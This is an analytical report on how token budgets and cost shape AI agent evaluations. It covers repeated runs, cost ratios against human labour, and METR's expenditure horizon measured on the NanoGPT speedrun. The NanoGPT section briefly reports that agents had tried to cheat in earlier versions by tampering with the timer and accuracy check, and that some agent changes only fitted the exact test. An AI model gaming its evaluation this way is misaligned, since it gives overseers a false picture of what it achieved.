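Agents that hit their token limit would not necessarily have succeeded with more tokens. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference. Evaluators have to raise the limit and check whether the score changes, as METR did with Claude Code.

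### One long run or several short ones

When a single run stops improving, more tokens may still help if the evaluator uses them to start new runs. joelbkr describes this pattern on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. One agent's score usually levelled off as it worked for longer, but the best score across attempts kept rising as the number of attempts grew. Picking the best attempt is easy on these tasks because they give agents a live score.

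In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied when starting again becomes the better choice. They gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 optimisation problems, such as writing faster code for graphics processors, and resumed any agent that stopped early. The problems are scored in different units, so the researchers compared results by Elo rating, the system used in chess. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of having the better result.

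Making more independent attempts raises the score at a known rate on this scale. If one person makes n attempts and another makes m attempts of the same kind, every attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the first person has the best result are n to m. Ten times as many attempts give odds of ten to one, a gain of 400 points, whatever the problem.

Several agents beat that rate early in a run because they could build on their own earlier work. By the largest budgets, all four had fallen below it in the pooled results from every problem. Past that point, an extra token helped more in a new run than in the existing one. On a puzzle about packing shapes, Liu and colleagues used this point to divide 100 million tokens among three runs. The result scored 264 points higher than one long run, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons, and 355 points higher than ten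 short runs.

The best way to divide a token budget among runs varies with the task and the model. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full token limit with ten runs that shared the same total. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions with at least one right answer rose from 42% with one run to 61% with ten. On SWE-Bench Pro, it rose only from 67% to 70%, and ten runs had no advantage until the total reached at least 23 million tokens. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, although the test had only 12 problems.

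### When two models swap places

If one model gains more from extra tokens than another, their ranking can depend on the budget. Imagine an older model that scores 30% with 1 million tokens and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase, and a newer model that scores 20% with 1 million but gains 25 points:

| Tokens per attempt | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 20% |
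| 2.5 million | 34% | 30% |
| 10 million | 40% | 45% |
| 50 million | 47% | 62% |

The curves cross at about 4.6 million tokens. The newer model would score four points below the older one in a test with AISI's smaller limit and 15 points above it in a test with the larger limit. Both results would be correct for their budgets, but only the second would show that the newer model could do much more with enough tokens.

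A difference in price per token moves the crossing point. If the older model costs $1 per million tokens and the newer one $2, they score the same at a budget of about $15, which buys about 15 million tokens from the older model and about 7 million from the newer one. At $10 the older model still scores higher, although the newer model scores higher when both use 10 million tokens.

### Whole curves or single scores

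AISI recommends publishing the whole curve of score against token budget, so that readers can tell a weak model from one that ran out of budget. In AISI's hypothetical, a model that solves 5% of cyber tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million, enough to change a decision about risk. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, made the same case in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In the abstract, he argues that single numbers obscure trends in capability and safety, and proposes that companies' safety frameworks account for realistic use with large budgets.

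McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of benchmark results, including company announcements, leaderboards and research papers, and found that 69% didn't give a token limit and 77% didn't give a time limit. Without those limits, readers can't tell which point on the curve of score against budget a result represents.

Testing with large token budgets may be too expensive for some groups. In AISI's March tests, an average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10. At that price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 per model, while paying one person $150 an hour to attempt a single 20-hour task would cost $3,000. A government institute can afford that, but an academic group testing dozens of models may not be able to. Some tasks also cost far more. Irregular, a security company that ran similar tests with AISI, paid nearly $100 per run on some of its hardest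 challenges.

AISI also found that each doubling of tokens added about the same number of percentage points. If going from 25 million to 50 million tokens adds three points, the next three points require going to 100 million, so the improvement per dollar falls as the budget grows.

It is also the noisiest part, because only a few hard tasks still have uncertain outcomes there. One success in five runs is compatible with a true success rate of either 5% or 50%, since those rates would produce that result 20% and 16% of the time, respectively. AISI acknowledges that its samples are large enough to show that success rises with budget, but too small to measure the rates precisely. A smooth curve can hide this uncertainty, because every point comes from the same runs and is affected by the same chance errors.

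People also need single numbers for practical reasons. A chart of progress over several years has room for one value per model, and a buyer comparing 20 models won't study 20 curves. AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens for its trend estimates so that it could compare models, and accepted that this understated what they could do. It later found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the understatement grows over time and the compromise becomes harder to defend.

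If only one token budget can be used, the right choice depends on the purpose. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success first falls as the budget rises, because more runs can finish, and then increases as more tokens go to runs that will never succeed. A buyer would choose a budget near the point where cost per success is lowest, but an evaluator who wants to know what a well-funded attacker could achieve has to use a larger one.

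A score can also carry a simple warning that it is incomplete. McFadyen and colleagues measure how steep the curve is at the limit:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a slope below one point is treated as nearly flat. A model that scores 57% with 15 million tokens and 60% with 30 million has a slope of about ten. Reporting "60% at 30 million tokens, still rising by ten points per tenfold increase" takes one line, and the evaluator can calculate the slope from completed runs.

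## Whether longer tasks are becoming more expensive relative to human labour

An agent usually needs more tokens for a longer task, but a person also needs more hours, so higher spending alone doesn't make AI labour less competitive. The comparison depends on the cost ratio, which is the AI's cost on a task divided by the cost of paying a person to do it. Suppose a person costs $150 an hour, one agent costs $4 to run on a one-hour task, and its successor costs $32 to run on an eight-hour task. Spending has risen eightfold, but both agents have a cost ratio of 2.7%. If the successor cost $320 instead, its cost ratio would be 27%.

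Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, reserves the term "inference scaling" for progress that comes from a rising ratio of AI cost to human labour cost. Such progress eventually stops being useful because buyers will prefer to hire a person. An agent that handles longer tasks at the same ratio can keep improving without reaching that limit. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this second kind, with some exceptions, such as the advances behind AI's gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

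The charts in Greenblatt's post use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't show which kind of progress has happened. Two other analyses used METR's results and reached opposite conclusions on that question.

### Ord's hourly cost

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the best agents were probably becoming more expensive relative to people. Over seven years, the number of parameters in leading models had grown about 4,000-fold, and the tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. Models had also become far more efficient, but Ord thought it plausible that the cost of METR's best results had still grown exponentially. If that cost was growing faster than the time horizon, then in his view METR's trend would increasingly show what was possible rather than what was practical.

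Ord calculates an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of completing a task at the agent's 50% time horizon by the task's length in human hours. If an agent costs $20 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, even if it finishes in ten minutes. Dividing the hourly cost by a person's hourly wage gives the cost ratio.

Ord took the cost from a METR chart, published with its GPT-5 results, that plots time horizon against the money allowed per attempt. METR's total spending on each model was unsuitable because it is sometimes far more than the model needed to reach its plateau. Both of the chart's axes are logarithmic, so every constant hourly cost is a straight line with a slope of one, since doubling both the budget and the horizon leaves the hourly cost unchanged. The human line is nearly straight, while the agents' curves rise steeply and then flatten.

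Let H(x) be the horizon at a budget of x dollars per attempt. The hourly cost is then:

hourly cost = x / H(x)

The slope of the curve on the logarithmic chart is the percentage by which the horizon grows when the budget grows by 1%. While the slope is above one, the hourly cost falls because the horizon grows faster than the budget, and once the slope drops below one, the hourly cost rises. The hourly cost is therefore lowest where the slope equals one, which Ord calls the sweet spot. Ord places the saturation point where the slope has fallen to 0.1, so that 10% more money buys a horizon only 1% longer, but acknowledges that the choice of 0.1 is somewhat arbitrary.

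On this chart, a person costs at best $120 an hour. The agents' cheapest points range from $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Their costs are much higher further along the curves:

| Agent | Point on the curve | Hourly cost | Implied budget per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 | – |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute horizon | $13 | about $10 |
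| GPT-5 | Two-hour horizon | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |

By these figures, o3 costs nearly three times as much as a person for a 50% chance of success. Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest points and at saturation. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that practical use of agents will fall further and further behind METR's trend.

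Ord lists several weaknesses in this evidence. The chart covers few models, and Ord didn't plot hourly cost against release date or calculate any correlations. The jumps at the end of some curves make the plateau hard to locate. The most serious problem is that METR estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from that of o1, an older and particularly expensive model. Ord warns against relying on the comparison between those two models and human wages, since their true costs could be several times lower. o3 and GPT-5 also account for much of the apparent rise in hourly cost, so the trend is uncertain too.

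Ord found a similar pattern in a later METR chart that uses tokens instead of dollars and includes more models. The chart doesn't rely on price estimates, but METR cautions that differences between scaffolds and between companies' APIs can make token totals misleading to compare. For example, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used more tokens per action partly because its API couldn't generate several candidate responses to one request. In a later exchange with readers, Ord agreed that the analysis used only a subset of METR's data, which was enough to raise the question but not really to answer it.

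### What successful runs cost

A reader commenting on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggested checking whether inference costs were doubling faster than time horizons. Another commenter linked to an analysis of METR's run data. That analysis, published in 2026 on the same blog and on the forum LessWrong, is the most detailed reply to Ord so far.

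The reply estimated the cost of each run by multiplying its tokens by the average of the model's input and output prices. The prices came mostly from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. For each model, the reply calculated the median ratio of run cost to human labour cost across successful runs on tasks between about 0.8 and 1.3 times the model's 50% horizon. For current frontier models the ratio was roughly 3%, or $4.50 for each hour the task would take a human paid $150 an hour. The ratio showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

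Using a narrower or wider range of task lengths didn't change this result. At the 80% horizon, cost ratios were still below one and showed no upward trend, although o1 and o1-preview were noticeably more expensive than other models. Including failed runs raised the median for those two and for o3, but made little difference for most others.

Costs also appear low in METR's own figures. Kwa and colleagues reported that more than 80% of successful runs in the original study cost less than a tenth of what it would have cost to pay a person about $144 an hour for the same work. According to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, recent models are limited to about 8 million tokens per attempt. Rein estimates that on the longer tasks this is at least ten times cheaper than paying an expert.

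In the reply, cost ratios among successful runs also fall as tasks get longer. The author attributes this to selection, since agents pass few long tasks and probably pass the cheap ones. The token limit must also contribute. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the limit of 8 million tokens caps the cost of a run at $80. That is 53% of a person's $150 fee for a one-hour task, but only 3.3% of the $2,400 fee for a 16-hour task. An agent that needed $500 of tokens to finish the longer task would reach the limit and fail.

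The falling ratio therefore doesn't show that agents are more economical on long tasks. But the limit doesn't weaken the reply's main argument. METR measured the rise in time horizons under limits of this kind, so agents can't have achieved those horizons by spending more than METR allowed.

### The affordable time horizon

The reply's author also asked how much progress would remain if buyers refused to pay more than a small fraction of the human cost. The affordable time horizon is the longest task on which an agent has at least a 50% chance of both succeeding and staying under a cost cap. For a task of length t:

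P(success within the cap) = P(success) × P(within the cap, given success)

The author estimated the two probabilities separately because they move in opposite directions as tasks get longer. Success becomes less likely, but a successful run becomes more likely to fall under a cap set as a fraction of human cost.

An agent whose chance of success on a task of t hours is 2 / (2 + t) has an ordinary 50% horizon of two hours. If 90% of its successes at every length fall within the cap, its affordable horizon is the length at which it succeeds 56% of the time (0.5 / 0.9), which is 1.6 hours. If 75% fall within the cap, the affordable horizon is one hour. If fewer than half do, the agent has no affordable horizon, because even on the shortest tasks it succeeds within the cap less than half the time.

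The author tried cost caps from a quarter of human cost down to 1/32. The strictest, 1/32, allows $4.69 per hour of human work at METR's $150 rate. The affordable horizon had doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months since 2024, with little difference between the strictest cap and no cap. When the required chance of success was 80% instead of 50%, the doubling time was 2.8 to 3.1 months.

A cap can shorten models' horizons even though these doubling times are similar, because halving every horizon would leave the growth rate unchanged. Strict caps also exclude some models, so the trend at 1/32 of human cost describes only the models cheap enough to qualify. The result therefore can't show that every leading model stayed affordable, though this may not matter to a buyer, who needs only one good, affordable model at a time.

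### Why the two analyses disagree

The disagreement is clearest for GPT-5. In the reply's data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, less than 1% of what a person would charge. But its fitted time horizon reached that range only with a budget of more than $10 per attempt.

Both figures can be correct because the time horizon depends on results from the whole set of tasks. Unfinished runs count as failures, so raising the budget adds successes on long tasks, which cost more in total even if they are cheap per hour. Above $10, most of the growth in GPT-5's horizon came from tasks of four to 16 hours. Ord's method divides the budget needed for those long tasks by the much shorter 50% horizon.

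The imaginary agent used to illustrate METR's curve isolates the effect. Its six attempts at each task produced five passes at 24 minutes, four at one hour, two at four hours and one at ten hours. Suppose every success costs exactly $5 per human hour, so successes on the four tasks cost $2, $5, $20 and $50. Fitting METR's curve at three different budgets gives:

| Budget per attempt | Successes within budget | Fitted 50% horizon | Budget divided by horizon |
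|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 9 of 24 | 1.1 hours | about $5 an hour |
| $20 | 11 of 24 | 1.6 hours | about $12 an hour |
| $50 | 12 of 24 | 2 hours | $25 an hour |

By Ord's measure, the agent's hourly cost rises fivefold, even though the agent costs the same per hour on every task it completes. The increase from 1.6 to two hours comes from a single success on the ten-hour task, which requires raising the budget from $20 to $50.

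Oddly, that success also lowers the fitted 80% horizon from 35 minutes to 30. The curve has only two parameters, so a better result on a very long task makes it less steep and changes the predicted success rate at every length. METR (2026) describes the same problem in a January note on the limitations of time horizons. A fitted horizon summarises the agent's results at every length, so the budget needed to reach it isn't the price of a task of that length.

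The reply applied a version of Ord's method to the newer data and got hourly costs of $5 to $59, which were 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of successful runs near each model's horizon. Ord's upward trend would remain if the method inflated every model's cost by the same factor, but a factor that varies this much can create or hide a trend.

The difference in method is only part of the explanation. Ord's chart showed hourly costs as high as $350, but the same method gave at most $59 with the reply's data. Using o1's prices for o3 and GPT-5 probably accounts for part of that gap.

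### How far to trust the 3% figure

On average, a buyer pays more per success than the median successful run costs, because failed runs cost money too. Suppose a buyer limits GPT-5 to $10 per attempt on 90-minute tasks. Half of the attempts succeed and cost $1.29 each, and the rest fail after using the full $10. The average attempt costs $5.65, so with independent retries each success costs $11.29. That is almost nine times the cost of the median successful run, but only 5% of the $225 that a person would charge.

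Checking the output and hiring people for tasks the model can't do could each matter more than the cost of failed runs. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, two attempts add $75 of labour, and the total rises to 38% of the person's fee. In METR's tests, GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. Retrying doesn't help with those tasks, so a buyer who needs them done still has to hire somebody.

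Counting only successful runs should distort the trend in cost relative to human labour less than it distorts the level. The reply compares each model at its own 50% horizon, where by definition about half of attempts succeed, so the selection is about equally strong for every model. The result with failures included points in the same direction.

The price estimates are rougher because averaging the input and output prices assumes that a run contains equal numbers of input and output tokens. The imaginary 12.2-million-token run, which was mostly cached input, cost $10.51 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices. This method would put its cost at $293, because the average of those prices is $24 per million tokens. The author found the estimates reasonable after comparing them with the exact costs METR had recorded for a few runs, so METR's runs may be less extreme. If most tokens are input, the method overstates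 the cost of agents, which would strengthen the conclusion that they are cheap.

Errors that affect only some models are more likely to distort the trend. For example, OpenRouter's price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was twice Anthropic's own. Overstating an old model's cost by a factor of two could hide a doubling in the cost ratio since then, though not a tenfold rise. METR also used different scaffolds for different models, and the author couldn't correct for that.

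The human side of the ratio is also uncertain. METR's January note puts the usual error in a time horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. Ord divides by the horizon to get an hourly cost, so his figure is off by the same factor. The reply's cost ratio is less sensitive, because the horizon only determines which tasks it includes. But both analyses depend on human times, which are mostly estimates for the longest tasks. If METR's estimates for those tasks are twice the true times, a measured ratio of 3% should be 6%.

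The choice of which person to compare the agent with makes a larger difference. On repairs to METR's own software, maintainers worked 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. If both earn the same wage, an agent that costs 3% as much as a contractor would cost 15% to 54% as much as a maintainer.

Real work may also be less favourable to agents than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. A commenter on Greenblatt's post argues that much of an engineer's day is spent working out what the task is. An experienced engineer can use knowledge of the product and its users to rule out bad approaches early, while an agent without that knowledge may use tokens exploring them. If so, costs could rise faster than task length on loosely specified work. Neither analysis has data on this or includes the cost of compute for experiments.

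### What each measure can answer

Ord's hourly cost is based on how much an evaluator must be prepared to spend on any single attempt to reproduce a given time horizon. That is useful for planning a test, but it is a poor guide to the average bill, because most successful runs stop well short of the spending limit. The cost ratio measures the typical cost of success on tasks near the edge of an agent's ability. The reply concludes that METR's trend has not depended on AI becoming more expensive relative to people, and its evidence is stronger than Ord's because it used more models and more recent data and measured the cost of individual runs.

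The answer applies to successive models, each tested near its own horizon, so it doesn't mean that one model can do ever longer tasks at 3% of human cost. In its July review of metrics, METR notes that the ratio of human to agent cost is the same at every target score only if the human and agent budget curves have the same shape. In practice the agent's curve usually flattens sooner, so its cost advantage shrinks as the target rises.

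How quickly the advantage disappears depends on how the chance of success falls with task length. Suppose each attempt costs 3% of the human fee and the task is eight times as long as the agent's horizon. On the curve p = h / (h + t), one attempt in nine succeeds, and a success costs 27% of the human fee. If the agent instead had a constant risk of failure throughout the task, its chance of success would halve each time the task grew by one horizon. One attempt in 256 would then succeed, and a success would cost 7.7 times the human fee. Ord now thinks the risk of failure is probably not constant, which makes repeated attempts somewhat more practical, but has suggested that the cost of checking the attempts may become the main obstacle.

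Spending more on a single run can also extend what a model can do, as the AI Security Institute found on cyber tasks. The reply's author considers this a bonus on top of METR's trend, since buyers can decline the extra spending if it is too expensive. That holds as long as models keep improving at low budgets. Greenblatt expects that in some fields where answers are easy to check, doubling the horizon might take eight times as much compute. Each such doubling would multiply the ratio of agent cost to human cost by four, so an agent that started at 3% of the human cost would reach 12%, then 48%, then 192%. In the AXRP interview, Rein also expects very long tasks to become expensive, and thinks it will then be important to measure cost and success together.

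A capability that is expensive when it first appears may become cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* notes that every model in Ord's analysis was among the best available when it was released, so the analysis leaves out later price falls. These happen partly because developers can train smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones. METR's review cites research which found that a fixed level of capability becomes dramatically cheaper over time, while the best available performance keeps getting more expensive. How far practical use trails the frontier depends on how quickly prices fall after each advance, which can't be read from Ord's chart because it records each model at a single set of prices.

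## The budget at which people become the better buy

A cost ratio suits a task that an agent either finishes or fails. Much research is never finished in this sense. An engineer who makes a program 1% faster can look for another 1%, and so can an agent. For such work, it is more useful to compare how much improvement each delivers for the same money. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy below that budget, and the person is the better buy above it.

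### Where the two curves cross

The measure needs two curves. One is the agent's budget curve, in dollars that cover both tokens and experiment compute. The other shows how much improvement people deliver for a given amount of spending, which evaluators estimate from past work on the same problem. If A(x) is the agent's improvement for x dollars and H(x) is the person's, the expenditure horizon is the largest x for which:

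A(x) ≥ H(x)

Suppose a person delivers a 1% speedup for every $2,500. An agent reaches 1% after $500, climbs slowly to 1.6% by $3,000 and then stops improving. The person reaches 1.6% at $4,000, so that is the expenditure horizon. With $10,000, the person reaches 4% and the agent is still at 1.6%. If an agent levels off before the person catches up, its horizon is its final percentage speedup multiplied by what a person charges for each 1%, and cheaper tokens can't raise it.

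Unlike a time horizon, this method includes the budget in its result. It also records the size of each improvement rather than just a pass or fail, so METR needs fewer runs to tell two models apart.

The curves cross only if the agent starts ahead and its returns diminish faster than the person's. The horizon is zero if the agent never gets ahead, and there is no horizon if it stays ahead at every budget. In the latter case, METR would state the agent's returns directly, in dollars per 1% improvement. If the curves are nearly parallel, a small error in either one can move the crossing a long way.

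Two earlier benchmarks suggested that crossings were common. RE-Bench (2024), METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, and PaperBench (2025), which tests whether agents can replicate research papers, both compared people and agents as they used more time or money. Agents did better at small budgets, and people did better at large ones. Neither benchmark used the crossing as a measure of ability. RE-Bench's comparison of spending also left out experiment compute, which can be most of the cost of running an agent.

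### Why an agent's lead runs out

If an agent beats a person with $1,000, it is tempting to run it ten times and expect ten times the gain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why that may fail. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple, while a robot picks quickly but reaches only the low ones:

apples left = λ · exp(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · exp(−r_H·x_H)

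Here λ is the share of apples that agents can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which that spending finds the remaining apples. The first term covers the low apples, which people and agents can both pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

Take a tree of 100 apples with 20 in the agent's reach. For each $1,000, let r_A be 1 and r_H be 0.05, so that the agent's first $1,000 finds 63% of the low apples and the person's finds 5% of all of them. Each working alone would pick:

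| Spending | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 13 | 5 |
| $2,000 | 17 | 10 |
| $4,400 | 20 | 20 |
| $10,000 | 20 | 39 |

The expenditure horizon is $4,400. If the buyer then spends another $4,400, the agent finds about a quarter of an apple and the person finds 16.

In the model, the horizon also depends on who worked on the problem before. If people have already picked half the apples at every height, the agent and the next person both find half as many, and the curves still cross at $4,400. But if another agent of the same kind has already spent $1,000 on the tree, most of the low apples are gone and the horizon drops to about $1,200.

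Agents have found easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty cite a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. It kept about 20, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy considered the improvements real but not groundbreaking.

The evidence that people can achieve better results than AI systems is weaker. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, a new human-devised training algorithm called Muon cut the training time by 21%. Two of the patches credited to AI systems each cut it by roughly 1%. But Muon came early, when large gains were still available, and METR found that the four AI-credited records looked much like a random sample of recent human ones.

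The model is also partly circular because it defines a low apple as one that an agent can find, so it can't predict which improvements agents will find. It also assumes that people and agents search at random, though both can direct their attention. Even without the model's hard ceiling, a person will eventually catch up if each doubling of the budget doubles the person's speedup but adds only a fixed amount to the agent's.

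### The human price of a faster NanoGPT

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors to train a model with 124 million parameters until its prediction error on held-out text falls to a fixed level. They may change almost anything about the training method. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes.

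The contest suits the measure because progress has been fairly steady, anyone can check a result in minutes, and the public history gives some idea of what people put in. The model is tiny by current standards, but ideas from the contest sometimes carry over. For example, developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, have adopted Muon.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who together set 25 of the records. They recalled spending about 142 hours on six of those records, which had a combined speedup of 9.8%, so each 1% took about 14 hours. They spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

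METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussion behind each record and estimate how long a skilled engineer would have needed. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%. On the six records from the interviews, Opus had underestimated the total by 37%, so METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58. The result was about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

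The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correction ties the model's estimates to what the contributors remembered. The correction has a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.62, which alone would allow a price from about $1,600 to $3,900. Opus's estimates for individual records were also poor. It estimated seven hours for one that had taken its contributor 40 hours, much of it spent reading and experimenting.

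The price also leaves out some human effort. One contributor reported spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That is 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. METR didn't count the work behind published papers that inspired some records, or the time of people who tried but never set one. Leaving out the contributors' computing costs matters less, because they spent $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records, or around $300 per record, compared with about $3,600 of labour.

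METR treats the price of each 1% improvement as constant, so the human curve is a straight line. The estimated price stayed roughly level as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, although improvements usually get harder to find. METR doubts that the price would stay level over a wider range.

### What six agents achieved

METR started six agents, each with a different model, from the 78th record, a training time of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on tokens and experiments, with access to 32 H100s. The scaffold pushed the agents to keep working and let them time their solutions as often as they liked. METR put the timer and the accuracy check where the agents couldn't edit them, because agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions.

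METR's choice of starting point was a compromise. It first tried the 12th record, from November 2024, but newer models had memorized what people did next, and one wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". METR then questioned models about records after the 78th and found no sign of memorization. But starting late meant that the code already contained some work by agents, which should shorten the horizon under the apple-picking model. Training models on the contest could also affect the results, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they do this.

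After the runs, METR re-timed every apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, so their expenditure horizons are zero. The other four agents had horizons of $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300, while Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5% and had a horizon of $3,300.

A 1.5% speedup saves about 1.3 seconds of training, roughly the average saving for the six human records in the interviews. At METR's price, $10,000 of human labour would have bought a 4% speedup. Even the best horizon is small compared with the $250,000 that METR estimates people have put into the whole contest.

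These results are preliminary and come from a single run per model. METR's error bands reflect the noise in the timings, but not how much the same agent's performance might change on a second attempt. The results are too limited to conclude that Opus 4.8 is better at this work than GPT-5.5.

### How the horizon depends on the human price

METR recalculated the horizons for the two best agents with a lower and a higher price for human work. Multiplying out gives the speedup at each crossing:

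| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 horizon | Speedup at crossing | GPT-5.5 horizon | Speedup at crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

The $14,400 figure for Opus is above METR's stated limit of $10,000 per run. METR's summary mentions spending of more than $10,000 but gives no figure for each model. Unless the Opus run went far over the limit, nobody observed a person catching up with the agent at $14,400. That figure is the budget at which a person would match the final Opus speedup if the agent found nothing more after its money ran out. The newer models' curves were still rising after thousands of dollars of spending, so "more than $10,000" is a safer reading. GPT-5.5's $9,400 is just within the limit.

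METR argues that an error in the human price should barely change the speedup at the crossing, because the agents' curves flatten. This holds between $2,500 and $10,000, but not at $1,000, where the crossing moves back to the steep start of the curve. The Opus horizon then shrinks to less than a twentieth of its main estimate, and GPT-5.5 moves ahead of Opus. The interval for the human price extends down to $1,600, which lies between the first two rows, so the true horizon could be well below $3,300 even without any error in the agents' results.

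### Experiments and usable gains

Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier for each graphics processor, 32 cost $96 an hour, close to two-thirds of the engineer's wage. The agents had continuous access to them and ran many experiments, probably wastefully. The contributors, who paid for much of their computing themselves, mostly tested ideas on a single processor and saved the full set of eight for final checks.

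METR expects that a more economical setup would cut costs sharply but hardly change the horizons. The arithmetic supports this at $2,500 per 1%, where a final speedup of about 1.5% caps the Opus horizon at $3,750, only 14% above the measured value. At $1,000 per 1%, however, the cap is $1,500 and the measured horizon is $120, so cheaper experiments could raise the horizon substantially.

Some of the speedup was also unusable. The contest's maintainer judged that roughly 70% of the two best agents' ideas were fit to merge into the project, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only those ideas, the gains were about 0.9% and 0.5%, which a person would deliver for $2,250 and $1,250. This comparison is arguably fairer, because METR calculated the human price from changes that the project had accepted.

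GPT-5.5 studied the timing of each training step and overhauled the code that feeds data to the processors, a change the maintainer liked. Opus 4.8 found a better training schedule that needed about 60 fewer steps. The maintainer rejected changes that worked only because they fitted this exact test, such as freezing part of the network once the error was within about 0.001 of the target. The maintainer called much of the rest "mostly fiddling with knobs", and it was less likely to help with other models. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants, largely by adjusting a few settings.

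### When to stop paying the agent

A buyer who spends the whole expenditure horizon on an agent saves nothing, since a person would have delivered the same improvement for the same money. The agent should stop earlier, when the next dollar would achieve more in a person's hands. METR calls the amount saved by then the cost saving:

cost saving = the largest value of (P(x) − x)

P(x) is what a person would charge for the improvement that the agent delivers with x dollars. In the example at the start of this section, the agent reaches a 1% improvement for $500. A person would charge $2,500 for that, so using the agent saves $2,000. The agent's next 0.6% costs another $2,500, but a person would charge $1,500 for it. Spending a total of $3,000 on the agent therefore reduces the saving to $1,000, and at the $4,000 horizon the saving is zero.

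In the apple-picking model, the best point to switch is:

x_A = (1 / r_A) · ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)]

For the tree of 100 apples, this is about $1,560. By then the agent has found 16 apples, which would have cost about $3,440 from a person, so the buyer saves about $1,880, less than half the expenditure horizon. A buyer with $10,000 who switches to a person at that point gets 45 apples, compared with 39 from a person alone and 20 from an agent alone.

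METR acknowledges that the cost saving reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better, but prefers the expenditure horizon because it is easier to describe and estimate. The two amounts are close when an agent finds nearly all of its improvements almost at once, because the agent's work then costs very little, while a person would have to spend the whole horizon to match it.

### Newer models and people working with agents

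The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* lists Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 as newer models missing from the test. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 needs 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance. On NanoGPT, tokens were only 10–30% of the cost of most runs, so a 26% cut in token spending alone would lower the total cost by just 3–8%. Better ideas would matter more, and Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8.

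METR does not appear to have published an expenditure horizon for any of these models. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models were improving rapidly at abilities relevant to AI research, so the budget at which people become the better buy has probably risen since July. A new test on NanoGPT might therefore need a higher spending limit. If a person costs $2,500 per 1% speedup, an agent that achieved more than 4% in a $10,000 run would still be ahead of the person when its money ran out.

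The comparison also lacks a third curve, for people who work with agents. In principle, that curve should be at least as high as the other two, because a person can do the task alone or leave it to the agent, whichever works better. But people may misjudge when to use the agent. METR found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer with AI tools in early 2025.

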